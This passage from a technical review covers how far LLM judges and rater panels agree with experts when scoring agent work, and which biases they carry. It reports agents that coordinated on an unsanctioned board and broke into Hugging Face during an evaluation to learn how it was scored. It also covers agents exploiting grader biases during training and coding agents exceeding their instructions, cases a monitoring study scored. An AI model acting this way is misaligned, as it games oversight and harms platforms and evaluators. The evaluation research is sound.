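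The panel's majority matched the analysts' majority on 90.42% of the items, with a kappa of 0.81. Comparing the models with the expert ceiling requires individual ratings, because a majority vote removes some of each rater's errors. On average, a model and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of the items (kappa 0.69), slightly more than the 81.1% on which two analysts agreed (kappa 0.62). The models could have achieved this by making fewer random slips than the analysts, without knowing more about finance.

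Luan and colleagues also report 98.67% agreement between models and analysts, but only on the 2,867 items where the three models agreed with each other and the three analysts did too. On the other 1,185 items, the majority verdict of the models matched that of the analysts only about 70% of the time. Disagreement among the models was a useful warning that the analysts might disagree as well. The analysts were split on 60% of the items that divided the models and 17% of those on which the models were unanimous.

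After this test, the researchers relied on the panel alone. They kept a criterion only if the three models agreed on it for all ten reports, and if at least one report met it and at least one did not. This left 2,600 of the 14,450 criteria. The 90.42% was measured before this selection, so the selection did not inflate it. The remaining criteria probably produce even more consistent verdicts, but they were selected for agreement among models, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not prove a criterion correct. The models also judged each report without its sources, so an invented revenue figure could satisfy a criterion that required a revenue figure.

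The closest match between such scores and an expert's comes from cybersecurity. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents disk copies from ten cloud servers that the researchers had set up and attacked. The agents had to work out what the attacker had done and write a repair plan. Security experts divided the work into 280 checkpoints, such as finding a malicious scheduled task. At each checkpoint, an agent could earn up to 3 points for finding the problem, supporting the finding with evidence and identifying the cause, and up to 2 more for a correct and complete repair. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each read the agents' reports using command-line tools, and the final score was the average of their three scores.

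One security expert graded 60 of the checkpoints, with ten trajectories for each, using the same rubric and without seeing the panel's scores. The correlation between the expert's scores and the panel's was 0.96, weighted kappa was 0.94, and the average error was 0.15 points. The panel was slightly stricter than the expert.

These results are excellent for realistic agent work, but with only one expert, they can't be compared with how well experts agree with each other. The panel's scores also matched the expert's more closely than the judges' scores matched one another. Any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of all checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.87. Averaging removes some of the judges' individual errors, which explains part of the difference. But if three raters correlate at 0.87 with one another and their errors are independent, their average can correlate with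 anyone's scores at no more than about 0.98. A correlation of 0.96 leaves almost no room for mistakes by the expert, so a second expert or a new sample would probably give a lower figure.

### A medical jury that kept the order but scored too low

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tested a panel of LLM raters on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. The study clearly shows that a panel can rank work correctly but still misjudge how good it is, although the work scored was not an agent's.

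Two physicians examined each case separately, then agreed on a diagnosis and their reasons for it. They scored an LLM's diagnosis of the same patient against this reference, and in 30 cases they also scored the ward doctors' diagnosis. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for the main diagnosis, the clinical reasoning, patient safety, and the differential diagnosis (the list of possible explanations at admission). The ward doctors received no score for reasoning because they had not recorded it. The LLM jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Each model received the physicians' diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer, and the jury's score was the average of the three. To measure the expert ceiling, meaning how closely experts agree with each other, a second pair of physicians rescored 30 of the LLM diagnoses from the same information as the jury.

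| Quality scored | Jury's average score compared with physicians' | Rank correlation, jury | Rank correlation, second physician panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | 0.9 lower | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.3 lower | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.0 lower | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.9 lower | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The LLM jury's ranking of the diagnoses was closer to the first physician panel's than the second panel's ranking was, but the jury's scores were about a point lower than the first panel's on a five-point scale. The second panel's scores were much closer to the first panel's on average, although individual scores often differed.

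The low ceiling is uncertain because it comes from only 30 diagnoses. For the main diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval for the second panel's correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.67. On the same 30 diagnoses, the jury's advantage over the second panel was clear for clinical reasoning and weaker for the main diagnosis. The first physicians had seen the complete case file, but the second panel and the jury had not. Some of the disagreement between the two pairs of physicians may therefore reflect differences in information rather than judgment.

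A panel that is consistently too strict is fairly easy to correct. Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to estimate the expert score that corresponds to each model score. If physicians gave an average of 3.2 to the diagnoses a model scored 2, for example, every 2 from that model would become 3.2. The only restriction is that corrected scores can never fall as the model's scores rise. The researchers fitted the correction on four fifths of the diagnoses and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every diagnosis had been used for testing.

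Calibration removed the average gap and reduced the typical error from 1.4 points to 1.0 for the main diagnosis and from 1.7 to 1.3 for patient safety. The rank correlations hardly changed, because the method adjusts the level of the scores and is not designed to improve their order. An error of more than a point is still large for a decision about a single patient, but averages over many patients are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. The jury ranked eight diagnosing systems in nearly the same order as the physicians, with a Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings) of 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after.

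The study also counted severe errors, in which the first physicians rated a diagnosis dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2) and another evaluator scored it at least 3 points higher. The jury made such an error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, and the second physician panel on 16.7%. These percentages seem to correspond to 4 of 95 diagnoses and 2 of 12, so one different decision by the second panel would have changed its rate by about 8 percentage points.

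The jury's general strictness also helped keep its rate of severe errors low. It scored safety 0.9 points lower than the physicians on average, so it seldom gave any diagnosis a score high enough to count as a severe error. Calibration raises the jury's scores and might therefore raise this error rate. Combining three models did not prevent severe errors either, because the models tended to make the same ones. In five of the eight cases where at least one model made a severe error, at least two of the three did. One of the models, o3, had a lower rate alone (3.2%) than the jury.

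The physicians were sometimes wrong too. They marked one diagnosis as dangerous because it seemed to omit tuberculosis, but tuberculosis was on the list. In another case, they considered the patient's age, which the jury did not know. Experts who review a panel's worst disagreements should therefore expect errors in the reference scores and cases where the raters lacked evidence, as well as mistakes by the raters.

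### Single judges compared with experts

OpenAI's HealthBench treats each criterion decision as a yes/no classification and uses macro-F1 to compare a judge's verdicts with physicians'. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each made 82,500 decisions on 11 models' answers to 250 cases. The macro-F1 between the two groups, which is the ceiling for a judge's agreement with physicians, averaged 0.772 across the 11 models.

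| Rater | Average macro-F1 against the two physician groups |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' verdicts | 0.826 |

GPT-5.1 agreed with the two groups of physicians about as well as the groups agreed with each other, but it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This made its scores 14 to 17 percentage points too low. The physicians' disagreements mostly cancelled out, so the two groups' overall scores differed by only about 3 points. GPT-5.1's errors did not cancel out, because most were criteria it wrongly marked as unmet. A judge can therefore match the level of agreement between experts on macro-F1 and still estimate poorly how many criteria an answer meets. Zheng and colleagues use GPT-5.1 as their main judge despite this, partly because they want a conservative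 estimate.

The trained judge's result shows that a small model can learn how physicians apply a rubric, but it may overstate how well the judge would do on new cases. The training data came from 12 other models, so it did not include the answers used in the test. But the physicians had marked answers from all 23 models to the same 250 cases, so the training data probably included verdicts on the same criteria used in the test. A stricter test would keep whole cases out of the training data.

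The ceiling also depended on which model's answers the physicians were marking. Macro-F1 between the groups was 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.715 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5, so a ceiling measured on one agent's work may be wrong for another's. The physicians often disagreed about answers that were plausible overall but left something implicit, such as the follow-up plan or when to seek emergency care.

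Judging consistently is harder without a list of criteria. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI gave models tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the products included spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and needed more than an hour per comparison. An automated grader based on GPT-5 made the same comparisons.

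A preference for the model's work counts as 1, a preference for the professional's as 0, and a tie as 0.5. The agreement between two verdicts H and A is

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

so a tie and a clear preference agree by half. The grader's average agreement with an expert was 65.7%, and two experts' average agreement with each other was 70.8%.

The 5-point gap is more significant than it looks because random guessing would reach 50% on this measure. The experts beat that by 20.8 points and the grader by 15.7, so the grader's gain over guessing was about three quarters of the experts'. The figures leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader often could not handle, for example because it had no internet access or could run only Python. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's own strong models, a sign of self-preference. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a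 full substitute for experts and still recommend expert comparison.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested both the judge and its rubric. Models answered 615 questions about business school cases. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers against it. Three people with experience grading such cases then assessed the same ten answers. Each wrote their own rubric and scored the answers before seeing the automated checklist or score.

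The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.54. The judge scored answers 6.4 percentage points higher on average, and 40% of its scores were within 10 points of a human score. Human graders did not agree with one another much more often, with 46.7% of their pairs of scores within 10 points. One answer received 0% from one grader and 100% from another.

Ten answers are too few to say much about the judge's accuracy. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The graders also compared the two scores directly, and in 74% of the assignments they preferred the automated score or considered it equivalent to their own. This is weaker evidence than the blind scores, because the graders had already read the judge's reasoning, which may have persuaded them.

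Patel and colleagues also had three different LLM judges mark all 615 questions for three of the models. All three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but their rankings were identical on only 35% of individual questions. As with the medical jury, averages over many items gave a stable order even though the individual scores were unreliable. This comparison involved only LLM judges, so it cannot show whether experts would have ranked the models in the same order.

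### The results side by side

The ceiling in the last column uses the same measure as the main result beside it. None of these studies used a checking pass.

| Study | Raters | Agent task? | Experts and sample | Agreement with experts | Expert ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | Panel of three | Yes, research reports | 3 analysts; 4,052 criterion decisions | 84.8% between individuals, kappa 0.69 (90.4% and 0.81 between majorities) | 81.1%, kappa 0.62 |
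| Wang and colleagues | Panel of three | Yes, security investigations | 1 expert; 60 checkpoints, 10 trajectories each | Correlation 0.96, weighted kappa 0.94 | Not measured |
| Rouillard and colleagues | Panel of three | No, medical diagnoses | Pairs of physicians; 330 diagnoses | Rank correlation 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.11 to 0.40, from 30 diagnoses |
| Zheng and colleagues | Single judges | No, medical answers | 2 groups of physicians; 82,500 criterion decisions | Macro-F1 0.76 (GPT-5.1), 0.83 (trained judge) | 0.77 |
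| Patwardhan and colleagues | Single judge | Yes, professional work products | Experts from 44 occupations; up to 208 tasks | 65.7% on pairwise comparisons | 70.8% |
| Patel and colleagues | Single judge | No, business case answers | 3 graders; 10 answers | 40% of scores within 10 points (rank correlation 0.54) | 46.7% |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The same raters can produce very different figures depending on what they judge, so the table doesn't show that the security panel is the best or the business judge the worst.

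Easy criteria raise agreement. Suppose the evaluators add 100 trivial criteria to the invented data set, such as "The output is in English", which every output meets and every rater marks correctly. Agreement rises from 89% to 94.5% and kappa from 0.77 to 0.82, although the panel is no better at the difficult decisions. Real rubrics contain such criteria. Luan and colleagues' models were unanimous for all ten reports on 3,687 criteria, and every report met 1,056 of these. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which three test models had scored above 50%, which left harder material.

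Panel scores correlate more strongly with expert scores when the outputs vary more in quality, even if the panel's errors stay the same size. Suppose a panel's scores typically miss the experts' by 6 points out of 100 in either direction. If the outputs range from terrible to excellent, so that the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation is 20 / √(20² + 6²), or 0.96. If the outputs are of similar quality and the standard deviation is 5, the correlation is 5 / √(5² + 6²), or 0.64. A team choosing between two strong agents is in the second situation, so a high correlation from a benchmark with 23 models of very different ability, like *SecRespond*, is a poor guide to how reliable the choice will be.

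Pooling data from different tasks can have an even stronger effect. Suppose the experts and the panel both give the agents an average of 80 on an easy task and 20 on a hard one. Within each task, both sets of scores vary by about 5 points, but the panel's scores are unrelated to the experts'. The panel's scores then don't show which agent the experts rated higher on either task, yet the correlation over all the data is 0.97, only because both sets of scores are higher on the easy task. Evaluators who want to compare agents should calculate the correlation within each task and then average the results.

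Sharing a rubric also raises agreement. The human graders in *FrontierFinance* used the same detailed rubric and agreed almost perfectly. The three graders in Patel and colleagues' study wrote separate rubrics, and fewer than half of their scores were within 10 points of each other. A shared rubric tests only whether a rater applies given criteria as an expert would. Scores from separate rubrics also depend on whether experts choose similar criteria.

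The number of experts also matters. If a study uses only one, nobody can tell whether the panel matches professional opinion or just that person's habits. When there are several experts, agreement depends on how the evaluators combine their verdicts. Luan and colleagues' figure rises from 84.8% to 90.4% because it compares two majorities instead of two individuals. The expert majority is also a more accurate reference, so neither figure is wrong, but a reader who compares the 90.4% with another study's agreement between individuals will overestimate the panel.

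Comparing each result with its own ceiling avoids some of these problems, because the experts judged the same items with the same rubric. By this standard, most of the raters in the table did about as well as an individual expert. But a ceiling is easy to reach when experts disagree widely, as with the physicians whose rankings barely correlated and the business graders who differed by 100 points on one answer. In *FrontierFinance*, where the ceiling was very high, the judge fell far short of it even with the rubric. RuVerBench also had a high ceiling, and the best models there did about as well as careful human annotators, but that benchmark had removed ambiguous criteria.

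Readers also can't tell from the table whether a panel is better than a single judge, because no two rows use the same task, experts and measure. A fair comparison requires data from within one study. In Rouillard and colleagues' data, the jury's rank correlation for the main diagnosis was 0.68, compared with 0.64 to 0.65 for its members, and the confidence intervals overlap. Before calibration, each of the three models alone had a higher weighted kappa than the jury on all four qualities.

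### Larger claims with less validation

LLM ratings also support claims that matter far more than leaderboard rankings. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate relied largely on ratings from Claude models. People supervised the research, but supervising a project does not by itself verify a rater's judgment about who led it.

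If the raters and definitions were the same in both months, the low February figure is some evidence that the raters didn't often credit Claude with work that people led. But February may have had few borderline projects, while August could have had many in which Claude did most of the work and a person chose the direction. If such projects made up 30% of August's work and the raters wrongly said that Claude led a third of them, the August estimate would be 10 percentage points too high, and the growth since February would be exaggerated too. The best check would be to have the researchers who worked on a random sample of August's projects decide, without seeing the ratings, who led each one.

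In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, was investigating how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. With so many agents, much of the record would have gone unread if METR had not used models, so it gave them much of the transcript review, although it considered them less reliable than its own researchers.

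How much this weakens a finding depends on the kind of claim. To show that some agents coordinated an attack, researchers only need to read a few of the flagged transcripts and confirm what happened. The LLM raters only help find those transcripts, so their false alarms take time to check but do not affect the conclusion. A count is more vulnerable to rater errors. If 700 of 1,200 agents had truly joined an attack, raters with the invented panel's sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 would flag 765. Checking only the flagged transcripts would reveal the 100 false alarms but not the 35 agents the raters had missed, so people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts the raters had cleared.

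Motives are the hardest to establish. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This can't be proved from a log entry, and two careful readers could interpret the same transcript differently. At least two researchers should therefore read the same sample independently, because a model's disagreement with either of them can't be interpreted without knowing how often the researchers agree with each other.

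## Biases that remain and how to detect them

A biased rater tends to err in one direction, for example by scoring longer reports or work by a related model too highly. Such errors can remain after repeated calls and a panel vote, and even a small bias can determine which of two agents with similar scores ranks higher.

### Raters that favour related models

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may score its own work highly for the good reason that the work is good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got around this with criteria that a program can check. They used instructions such as "no commas" from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, and 5,685 software tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Twelve models answered the prompts and problems, then judged one another's answers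 and their own. The program supplied the correct verdict each time, so the researchers could count how often a judge passed a criterion that the answer had failed:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers / average false-pass rate on answers from other model families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to pass its own failures than those of unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, six of the twelve judges were above 1.5. On IFEval the ratios were lower, and most were within the margin of error of 1. The table gives the ratios for the largest model in each family. The last column shows how a majority vote of these five models treated each model's answers.

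| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 4.18 |

GPT-5's ratio could reach 20 only because it passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures. Its own failures may also be harder to spot, since a model that could see a bug in its code might not have written it. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest one. GPT-5 had only one of the panel's five votes, yet the panel still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from subtle mistakes that mislead every rater rather than from favouritism,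 and a panel can't remove that part.

In the invented data set, the panel wrongly passes 8 of the 40 unmet criteria, or 20%. With a self-preference ratio of 1.5, it would wrongly pass 12 for a related agent, raising the reported score from 65% to 69%.

No program can check the medical criteria in HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five large models. After they adjusted for each judge's general strictness, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by almost 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5 overrated its own by 4.6. The Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. Self-preference affected criteria with negative points more than those with positive points, and criteria about communication or emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. The majority vote included a model from every family, so it may share some of this bias.

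With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

A team without known answers can still test for self-preference by having raters from different model families judge the same agent's work. Looking only at how often a judge favours its own model can hide the bias when that model's answers are weak. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A judge built on Yi 1.5, an older open model, favoured Yi's answers in about half of their comparisons with other models' answers, while judges from three other families favoured the same answers only 42% of the time, a gap of about 8 percentage points. Judges from all four families favoured their own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges tended to prefer text that they found more predictable, which statistically explained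 much of the pattern, although the study can't show that predictability caused it.

Evidence on whether newer models favour their own families is mixed. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that help users with tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents 0.75 points higher relative to other agents than GPT-5.5 did, on a seven-point scale. It is unclear from this comparison which judge was biased, and both judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own families when scoring complaint-handling agents, though GPT-5 did so the least. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such effect for any of the three families it tested.

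The simplest remedy is to leave out raters related to the agents being compared, or to give every model family the same number of votes. This matters most in close contests. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, panels with one rater related to one of the two candidates disagreed with a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

### Harsh and lenient raters

Models also differ in how seriously they take the same fault. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 coding trajectories for severity, from 1 for no issue to 10 for catastrophic harm. A model had inserted faults into real coding sessions, such as exposed passwords or deletions that the user had not authorised. Two cases show how far apart the scores could be:

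| Rater | Agent ran a full production pipeline when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | Agent saved a website token that is public by design |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Missing evidence does not explain the gap. Sonnet 4.6 identified that the agent had exceeded its instructions but gave this less weight because the fix worked and the system was internal. GPT-5.5 scored the token case 7 despite identifying that the token gave little access. If a score of 7 triggered human review, GPT-5.5's scores would send both cases to a person, while the other three models' scores would send neither.

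Subtracting a rater's average error would not solve this. GPT-5.5 scores the pipeline case one point too low and the token case five points too high, so any fixed deduction that improves the token score makes the pipeline score worse. Several models working in stages produced the reference scores, though the researchers checked 100 of them by hand and agreed with 99.

Averaging scores from different companies' models reduced the error because the models' biases partly offset one another, while averaging repeated calls to a single model barely helped for most models. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between some Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so a panel drawn from one of these families would keep much of that family's bias. A mixed panel can also be too harsh or too lenient overall, especially after a checking pass that challenges only favourable verdicts.

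Calibration against expert scores directly corrects the overall level of the raters' scores. AICET fitted a correction for its 14 raters using five human-labelled data sets and reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best uncorrected ensemble. A team should calibrate separately for each type of fault if it has enough labels, because a single rater's average error in Apollo Research's study differed by up to 0.9 points between types.

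### Length, formatting and confident claims

The LLM judges of 2023 favoured longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether newer models still did, using 50 pairs in which both answers said the same thing but one was about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs presented the same content in plain prose and with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter or plain one.

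| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average. Formatting could justify some preference by making an answer easier to read, but the people's choices suggest a weaker preference than these four judges showed.

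Length bias is less clear-cut. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges preferred the complete one in at least 88% of pairs, so they were not just rewarding word counts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different measure on the MT-Bench questions and found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but cautions that other rubrics and tasks may give different results. In a late-2026 study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After the researchers had the summaries rewritten to nearly equal length, the slightly longer one still won 57%. The average difference was then about one word, so the remaining preference was more likely about content.

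A team can reduce the effect of formatting on content scores by converting agents' reports to plain text first, keeping tables and code intact, and scoring presentation under a separate criterion. Google recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion because good formatting can otherwise raise the score for accuracy, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Padding is harder to deal with because reports can't all be made the same length without losing information, and a model asked to shorten one may delete something that a criterion requires.

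The same guidance warns that raters reward confident-sounding answers even when they are wrong. Claims of authority can have a similar effect. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had correctly moved all 21 files it was asked to move, and a judge with access to the file system confirmed this. When the prompt added that a domain expert had "independently verified" that the agent did not succeed, the judge again confirmed that all 21 files had moved, but it marked the requirement as unmet based on an interpretation it called debatable. More evidence would not have helped, because the judge already had the decisive fact and interpreted it differently.

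An evaluator can test whether raters accept unsupported claims by adding a false one, such as "all tests pass", to a faulty output and leaving everything else unchanged. The remedy is to label the agent's statements as claims that need proof and to keep other evaluators' verdicts out of the prompt. If a program can check a claim, its result should decide whether the output meets that criterion.

### The order of answers, criteria and scores

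A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first. Soumik found almost no such bias when the two answers were identical, but that test is easy because a judge can declare a tie if it detects that they are identical. With different answers, the older open models that Awuni and colleagues tested named a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons after the order was reversed, and Gemma 2 did so in 78.8%.

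Random inconsistency alone can't explain Gemma's figure. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, the chance that two runs disagree is

2p(1 − p)

This is never more than 50%, so a higher rate means the judge is following the order. Recent models do much better. In *Reliability without Validity*, three Anthropic models had an average position bias of 0.020. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. This removes the advantage of being first but also discards any real preference the judge had, so close comparisons stay unresolved.

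Scoring one output at a time avoids this problem but introduces another, because the rater may favor a score for its position in the list of options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the list so that each of five scores appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased rater would then choose each position 20% of the time. On one set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose all five almost equally often. For five of the six models in the study, the bias was stronger with two options than with three or five, so raters that give met or not-met verdicts need this test too.

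When one prompt contains several criteria, their order also affects the scores. In the most extreme case, a criterion's average score moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale depending on its place in the list. Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents this.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores made practically no difference. Averaging over different orders helped the strongly biased models match human ratings. Three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Running the usual order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement.

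The order of the scores can affect which output wins. When Xu and colleagues averaged over several orders instead of using the usual one, the top answer out of four changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Many of these changes were probably between nearly tied answers, since the top answer also changed often with the least biased model.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that an LLM judge's scores can also depend on how the prompt labels the scores and which score it assigns to a reference answer. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examines whether judges still follow the rubric when the direction of the scale changes. A team can test its own judges by making 1 the best score instead of 5 and checking whether the numerical scores reverse.

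### Outputs that satisfy the grader but not the task

All these biases become more serious when developers use the scores to train agents or select the best output. Each round then favours whatever the raters reward, including qualities that have nothing to do with the task. If raters give undeserved credit for confident summaries, agents that write them will be selected more often without anyone intending it, and the panel's scores will rise even if the work is no better.

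Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up this process when a model's own family provides the training scores. The effect may take many rounds to appear. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports no sizeable gain specific to the judge guiding the revisions in a test with six rounds, but training a model involves far more feedback than that.

If an agent's panel score keeps rising during training while expert scores on fresh random samples stay flat, the agent may be learning to exploit the panel's biases. Using a different panel for the final evaluation helps, but only against biases that the two panels don't share.

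### A unanimous panel that ranks two agents wrongly

Agent B, from the invented data set, truly meets 60 of 100 criteria. Suppose its reports are long and state confidently that it has completed and checked every requirement. Agent A meets 66 of the same criteria, but its reports are brief and leave out some of what it did. Three raters from different model families score both agents and agree with one another on all 200 decisions.

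| Invented data | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria truly met | 66 | 60 |
| Met criteria that the panel passes | 60 | 57 |
| Unmet criteria that the panel passes | 2 | 8 |
| Panel's score | 62% | 65% |
| Panel's agreement with experts | 92% | 89% |

The panel puts B ahead by 3 points, although A is really ahead by 6. The votes can't be used to detect this error because the raters never disagree. There are no disputed cases to send to an expert, and majority, unanimity and veto rules all produce the same scores.

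Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity values would not help either, because this changes the distance between the scores but can't change their order. The team needs a separate expert-labelled sample for each agent, which would show that the panel underrates A by 4 points and overrates B by 5.

Rewriting B's reports to be as brief as A's, without changing the work they describe, would reveal the cause. If the panel's score for B then drops from 65% to 58%, those 7 points came from presentation, and they are more than B's lead over A.

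### A practical audit

An audit changes one thing that should not matter, or one thing that should, and observes what happens to the verdicts. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests keeping a fixed set of 50 to 200 test cases, small enough to rerun after every change. A team can use such a set for six checks:

1. **Repeat the calls.** Score the same outputs twice with identical prompts. The share of verdicts that change is the baseline for the other checks.
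2. **Swap the order.** Reverse the two answers in a comparison, or shuffle the criteria and score options when scoring one output.
3. **Change the length and style.** Pad, shorten or reformat an output, and have a person confirm that the content is the same. The verdicts should not change, except on criteria about presentation.
4. **Plant known errors.** Alter a figure, remove a required step or add a false claim that a test passed. Score the unaltered originals too.
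5. **Compare model families.** For each agent, compare the scores from related raters with those from unrelated ones, after allowing for each rater's general strictness.
6. **Recheck after an update.** Rescore the fixed set whenever the model, the prompt or the software that prepares the evidence changes.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose 4 of 100 verdicts change when the team repeats the same calls, and 12 change when it adds padding. If 11 of the 12 change from "not met" to "met", the rater favours length. If 6 change in each direction, the padding has made the rater less consistent but not more generous.

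These checks find only the biases someone thought to test for, so experts still need to review a random sample of ordinary outputs from each agent.

### After a model update

Replacing a rater with a newer version can change the scores even if the agents and the rubric stay the same. Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three open models on research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were different from those under version 3.1. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so someone who read only its explanations might not have noticed the change.

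They recommend about 200 test calls on items of known quality before a new version goes into use, with three questions in this order:

- **Can the new rater still tell good work from bad?** If more than half of its scores are the same, or it barely separates sound items from flawed ones, the team should not use it.
- **Has the ranking changed more than it does when either version repeats its own scoring?** If so, the team should rescore the earlier work or keep the old rater.
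- **Has only the general level moved?** If so, the team can calibrate the new scores.

The researchers chose the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them unchanged on the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and the test correctly indicated that calibration was needed. The two models' scores fell on opposite sides of the cutoff for 33% of a larger set of proposals. Calibration reduced this to 19%, which would still change many decisions for a team that uses a pass mark.

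Rescoring old outputs also helps to explain a sudden change in an agent's results. If the scores match the earlier ones, the rater has probably not changed, and the agent or its tasks have. But an unchanged rater can still become less accurate. It may agree less with people because users, policies or the mix of cases have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. The old test set can't reveal this, so the team has to keep adding recent outputs with new expert labels.
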